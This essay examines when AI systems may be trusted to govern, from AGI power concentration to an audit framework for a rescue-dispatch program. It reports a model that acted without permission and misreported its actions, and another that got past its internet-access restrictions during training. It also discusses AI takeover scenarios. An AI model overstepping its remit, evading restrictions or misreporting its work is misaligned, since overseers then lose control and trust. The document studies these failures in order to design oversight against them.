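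A leader's advantage over its rivals depends a good deal on how fast AI systems' capacity for research grows. Suppose this capacity doubles every $d$ months and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader can then do $2^{6/d}$ times as much research as the rival. If $d$ is 12, that is about 1.4 times as much, which is probably too little to make conquest possible. If $d$ is 1, it is 64 times as much.

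The argument therefore fails if bottlenecks slow progress, if competitors catch up quickly, or if the project needs outsiders who can withhold something essential. Forethought gives the example of countries that threaten war, or cut off parts for making chips, until they get access to the model. If the first premise is false, the AI, rather than the project, might take control. The project might also give its power away, though Forethought points out that this would still be the project's choice.

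"World government" is a slightly misleading name for what the premises would establish. They concern overwhelming power, but even de facto authority requires people to believe that the ruler has a right to rule. A board that had disarmed everyone could control them without that belief.

Forethought would prefer such a project to be public. Corporate governance was not designed for political power or tested with it, whereas democratic government has at least been tested. An AGI that obeyed a chief executive would probably make him an autocrat, and one that obeyed the board might do so too if he outwitted its members or colluded with them. Even if the board held firm, the largest shareholders would rule everyone else. Forethought also expects the state to take over a private project eventually, and thinks a hasty takeover would be worse than a planned one.

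But the note also gives a reason to prefer a company. A company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government can monitor it and seize control. Suppose a private project has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a world government, and an 80 per cent chance of being autocratic if it does. The overall risk of an autocratic world government is then 4 per cent. If a state project has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a world government and a 30 per cent chance of then being autocratic, the overall risk is 6 per cent, even though the state is less likely to rule autocratically once in power. These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the result. This reasoning is compatible with Forethought's position, which is only that the scenario makes public control *more* desirable, not that public control is best overall.

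The note proposes a coalition of democracies to counter the danger posed by a single state. In its simple model, each national leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic control. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance is $0.2^4$, or 0.16 per cent. The model assumes that each leader's chance is independent of the others'. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of a world crisis that makes each leader 80 per cent likely to want such control, and each is about 13 per cent likely to want it otherwise, each leader's overall risk is still 20 per cent. But the chance that all four want it rises to about 4 per cent, some 26 times higher. A coalition also gives little protection if one member holds all the computers and can run the AGI without the others.

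Most people would be outside the coalition. If it represented 800 million of the world's 8 billion people, nine in ten would live under a government they had no vote in. Forethought replies that global democracy is probably infeasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from a hundred million voters to everyone. It also cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, against 31 per cent in the likely member states. These are serious reasons to think the coalition would govern better than the alternatives, but they don't answer the excluded people's objection to being ruled by a government that only others can vote for. Erman and Furendal's chain would not reach these people.

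Forethought proposes promising outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty, and it wants the first arrangement to be temporary. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, whose members agreed to renegotiate its structure after some years. But Intelsat's members could enforce that agreement because none of them had overwhelming power. Under Forethought's assumptions, nobody outside the AGI project could enforce a deadline, so members the system couldn't run without would have to enforce it from inside.

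## Conditions for letting a system govern, and how they fail

A deadline for a system to give up power achieves nothing unless somebody can enforce it. Most other limits on a coordinating system also depend on enforcement, so whoever sets a limit needs a way to check whether it works. Seven conditions would cover most of what can go wrong. Officials can do much of the work these conditions require before a crisis, when they have time.

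| Condition | What it secures | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A named authorising body | Somebody with a right to decide chose the system and answers for it | Months of debate beforehand, almost nothing on the day |
| A published objective and weights | People can see whose needs count for how much, and object | Weeks for each change, unless officials have agreed on emergency settings in advance |
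| A bounded remit | Permission for one task doesn't grow into power over others | Minutes, when a good plan lies outside the limits and a person has to approve it |
| Reasons for decisions | Officials and courts can tell whether the system applied the published rule | Seconds to record them, much longer to read them |
| Appeal in time to matter | Somebody corrects a mistake while that still helps | Minutes or hours for the disputed decision |
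| An expiry date | Power ends unless somebody renews it | A debate about renewal, possibly during the crisis |
| A working alternative | Officials can afford to switch the system off | Regular drills, and slower work while the system is off |

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the law on such delegation can guide delegation to AI. He asks when AI should help govern AI, but the rules he describes apply more widely. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be very explicit when it delegates a very important question. The agency must give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of afterwards. It must let the public comment before it makes rules. Courts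 can enforce these requirements even when they know far less about the subject than the agency does.

In one of Caputo's examples, AI companies have limited resources for red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to expose weaknesses. He would consider letting an AI system allocate those resources if it explained its choices and a person approved very large shifts. This rule is attractive because it saves officials' attention for the decisions that could do the most damage.

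The comparison with agencies is weaker on punishment. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies can hold officials responsible because officials care about their careers and freedom. A developer can give a program an aversion to penalties, but anyone who controls the program can remove it. Treating the program as responsible anyway creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears. They blame this on the design of the institution and its software, and they set three requirements: clear human accountability, outputs that people can verify, and no damage to the bureaucracy's legitimacy or long-term stability.

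The authorising body must therefore consist of people who have real control over the system. Otherwise an official may take the blame for a program she can't control. Schmitz and Bryson call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish. An auditor can check for this by asking the named official to change one weight during a drill. If the change takes a week and needs the supplier's permission, the supplier has much of the power.

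Being able to read a rationing plan doesn't tell people whether a different plan would have helped more people. Schmitz and Bryson are therefore too optimistic about rationing when they think people can always check a system's work in a bureaucracy as long as laws and decisions remain readable.

### Reasoned, authored and answerable

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people recognise AI's power as rightful when it appears "reasoned, authored, and answerable". He wants institutions the public already recognises to adopt the rules. He also wants plain-language rulebooks, a log of every change, and an impartial review of disputed decisions.

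The word "appears" matters because Abiri is writing about legitimacy in the descriptive sense, as something people believe. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the outward forms of legality, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made Chinese respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This is further evidence that public belief is a poor guide to whether a system should be allowed to govern. Abiri recognises that procedures can mislead people, and he warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that constrain nobody. The procedures he proposes are good, but an auditor should judge them by whether they ever change a result.

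The auditor can check published weights by applying the published rule to the records of 100 past allocations and comparing the results with what the system did. If 12 results don't match, the system has a fault or is using an unpublished rule. A rule can also pass this check because it is too vague for any allocation to contradict it. To detect this, the auditor can have two engineers independently write programs from the rule's text. If the rule is "help the neediest first" and the two programs send 15 of 40 teams to different places, whoever writes the real program will decide where those 15 teams go.

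### Whether the public should write the principles

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) had earlier proposed a more ambitious kind of public authorship. The AI company Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri proposes that the public in each country write its own. After a public education campaign, people would submit proposals, a smaller group would draft the text partly out of public view, and voters or an elected body would ratify it. Developers would have to train every model above a certain size or capability on the ratified text. Special courts would hear complaints, and their rulings would help train later models.

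Under the proposal, the public would write the principles, and it has a much better claim to govern than a company has. The proposal is less useful for deciding who gets a rescue team. If the public adopted the principle that every life matters equally, an office could follow it by sending teams where the most people are trapped or where teams can reach the most people in time, and these may be different places. Abiri concedes that individual decisions would often remain opaque and that developers can't constantly retrain their models. A court ruling would therefore mostly help people affected by the next model. He also accepts that small countries would struggle to enforce their constitutions against global companies. A simple dispatch formula might fall below the size threshold.

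Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and openly assumes that training on principles works as its developers claim. Even if it does, a dispatch office would still need its own weights. A smaller version of his process would suit the office better. Residents would debate the objective of one rescue program, and their elected assembly would adopt it before the next disaster.

### Testing whether a system stays within its remit

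A capable system may not stay within the remit officials write for it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

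The model was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes hard. A rescue office would face the same trade-off. It wants a program that keeps looking for ways to reach people, but a persistent program may also try to get around the limits of its remit.

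The press reports give no failure rates, and GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose model, not a dispatcher. A system that only applies a fixed formula can't search for new tools. The case still shows that an updated system may exceed limits that the previous version stayed within, so officials need to repeat the tests after every update.

A useful test gives the system a reason to break its limits. Suppose its remit covers 40 teams, and the auditor runs 100 drills in which the system could reach more people by ordering a neighbouring region's crews to help. Even if it stays within its remit in every drill, the true rate of breaches could be as high as 3 per cent. A system that revises its plan every half hour makes 144 plans in three days, so at that rate it would exceed its remit about four times. The office should therefore also use safeguards outside the program to block breaches, for example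 by giving the system access to only its own 40 teams' radios. If the neighbouring crews are needed, an officer can call them.

Somebody also has to notice a breach and stop it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A ten-minute window for officials to object would have closed before the alarm. A drill should measure both how long it takes to detect a breach and how long it then takes to stop the system.

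People can break a remit too. An office permitted to use a program for rescue may start using it to decide which streets get water. An auditor can find this by comparing the record of the program's actions with the tasks the authorising body approved.

### Reasons that are true and appeals that come in time

The legal rule against reasons invented afterwards is especially important for language models, which can write a convincing explanation for almost any plan. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions, so an office shouldn't rely on a model's account of itself. Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's workings might eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about an agency's. For now, an auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a program's stated reason for sending few teams to a town is that the road was blocked,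 the auditor can rerun the plan with the road open. If the town still gets few teams, the blocked road probably wasn't the reason, though it could have been if some other fact was also enough to produce the same result.

An appeals process fails if rulings come too late or if the reviewer can't change anything. Suppose an aid office receives 200 appeals about daily food deliveries and upholds 30 of them. If each ruling takes nine days, those 30 families have each missed nine deliveries by the time they win. The auditor should check whether rulings come in time to help and whether repeated mistakes lead to a change in the rule. Abiri wants short, published deadlines and reviewers with guaranteed access to the records. He adds that an office's silence shouldn't count as a refusal.

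Someone trapped under a building can't appeal, so an official from her district has to be able to appeal for her, and the reviewer needs the power to move a team at once.

### An end date and a way to switch the system off

Abiri also proposes scheduled dates for amending the rules. An expiry date is stricter, but it fails when renewal becomes a formality. If an assembly has renewed a program six times without seeing new evidence or changing a setting, the program is in practice permanent.

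Expiry is a credible threat only if officials can manage without the system. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier may go bankrupt or lose interest in a product, and that a system a government can't do without could be used for blackmail. A supplier may also withdraw a model for good reasons. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped its most powerful models from using tools until it had taken further precautions. If a supplier paused a model that an office relied on for dispatch, the office would need another method within minutes.

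Written instructions for working without the system are a usable fallback only if staff have practised following them. An office can test this by switching the system off in an unannounced drill. If officials needed 25 minutes to place 40 teams by hand last year and need 70 minutes this year, they are losing the skill, and the office is becoming less able to refuse the supplier's demands. Schmitz and Bryson also want enough staff to absorb a crisis, which is a real expense for an office that bought the software to save money.

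### Forty rescue teams and ten minutes to object

Imagine an earthquake in a region with five districts and 40 rescue teams. The civil-protection office uses a supplier's program to divide the teams and revise the plan every half hour. Each plan takes effect after ten minutes unless a duty officer objects. The program calculates each district's share as

$$n_i = 40 \times \frac{f_i t_i}{\sum_j f_j t_j}$$

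and rounds to whole teams. Here $t_i$ is the estimated number of people trapped in district $i$, and $f_i$ is a travel factor. Summit is in the mountains, where teams spend about half of each shift on the road, so a person trapped there counts as half.

| District | People trapped | Travel factor | Teams | Teams if every factor were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Town | 400 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| Docks | 250 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
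| Mills | 200 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Orchard | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Summit | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The year before, the region's elected assembly passed a law allowing the office to use the program for 72 hours after an earthquake. The law sets the travel factors and the objective, which is to reach as many people as possible while they are still alive. Summit's representatives argued against their factor and lost, but won a guarantee of at least two teams for every district.

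**What the system does.** It sets a default for where the teams go.

The assembly has the most power over people in Summit, because its travel factor means they get two fewer teams. The office's director can reject a plan or switch the program off. The supplier has some influence through the estimates of how many people are trapped, but it can't update the program until the office has tested the new version on past earthquakes.

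The task is governmental by most of the philosophical tests. Teams have to follow the plan, and the police keep other people off the sites. The formula determines whose need comes first, and people under rubble have nobody else to turn to.

**The office's right to decide.** When the office replayed 50 past earthquakes, the program's plans reached more people than officials' plans. That is a strong reason to use the program, but the office's right to make those plans binding comes from the assembly's law. Summit has few voters and could lose every vote on such laws, so the guarantee of two teams is an important part of the case for this one.

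The program operates within set limits. The law names the director as responsible, and the office publishes the formula. The program stayed within its remit in 300 drills and can contact only the 40 teams. It records which figures changed each plan, and rerunning old plans confirms these records. Each district's liaison officer can appeal to a reviewer, who must answer within 15 minutes and can move up to two teams. The program's permission lapses after 72 hours unless an assembly committee renews it. In the last drill without the program, officials placed all the teams in 25 minutes.

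The ten-minute window is the weak point, because it treats an officer's silence as approval. An auditor plants one error in each of 20 practice plans. The officers catch all five errors that misplace at least five teams, but only four of the 15 that misplace one or two. Liaison officers know their own districts and have a better chance of spotting these smaller errors, which the reviewer can correct on appeal. The large errors are more worrying, because five cases are too few to show that the officers catch them reliably. The officers' true success rate could be as low as about half.

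The office may therefore let the program govern dispatch for 72 hours, with one amendment based on Caputo's rule about large shifts. A named officer must approve the first plan and any later plan that moves more than three teams into or out of a district. If nobody approves the first plan, officials place the teams by hand. If nobody approves a later plan, the previous one stays in force. This needn't slow the rescue, because an officer who is satisfied after four minutes can send the teams out immediately. With a ten-minute wait for objections, forty teams would lose almost seven hours of work between them even if nobody objected.

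Suppose instead that the assembly's law never mentioned travel factors and the published formula leaves them out. An engineer at the supplier set Summit's factor to one half because it seemed sensible, and nobody at the office noticed until the night of the earthquake. The plan is the same, but Summit has lost two teams because of a choice that nobody with authority made, and its representatives never had the chance to argue against it.

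The program may still advise the office that night, but its plans can no longer become binding just because nobody objects. The director herself has to choose between the two allocations in the table and record her reason. She may well keep the engineer's factor, since the law requires her to reach as many people as possible and travel takes up half of each shift in Summit. The teams should follow whichever plan she issues. She is accountable for the two teams, and afterwards she owes Summit's residents an explanation of why nobody had told them about the factor. The assembly should decide on the factor before the next earthquake. An auditor who had recalculated a single practice plan from the published formula would have found the two missing teams months earlier.
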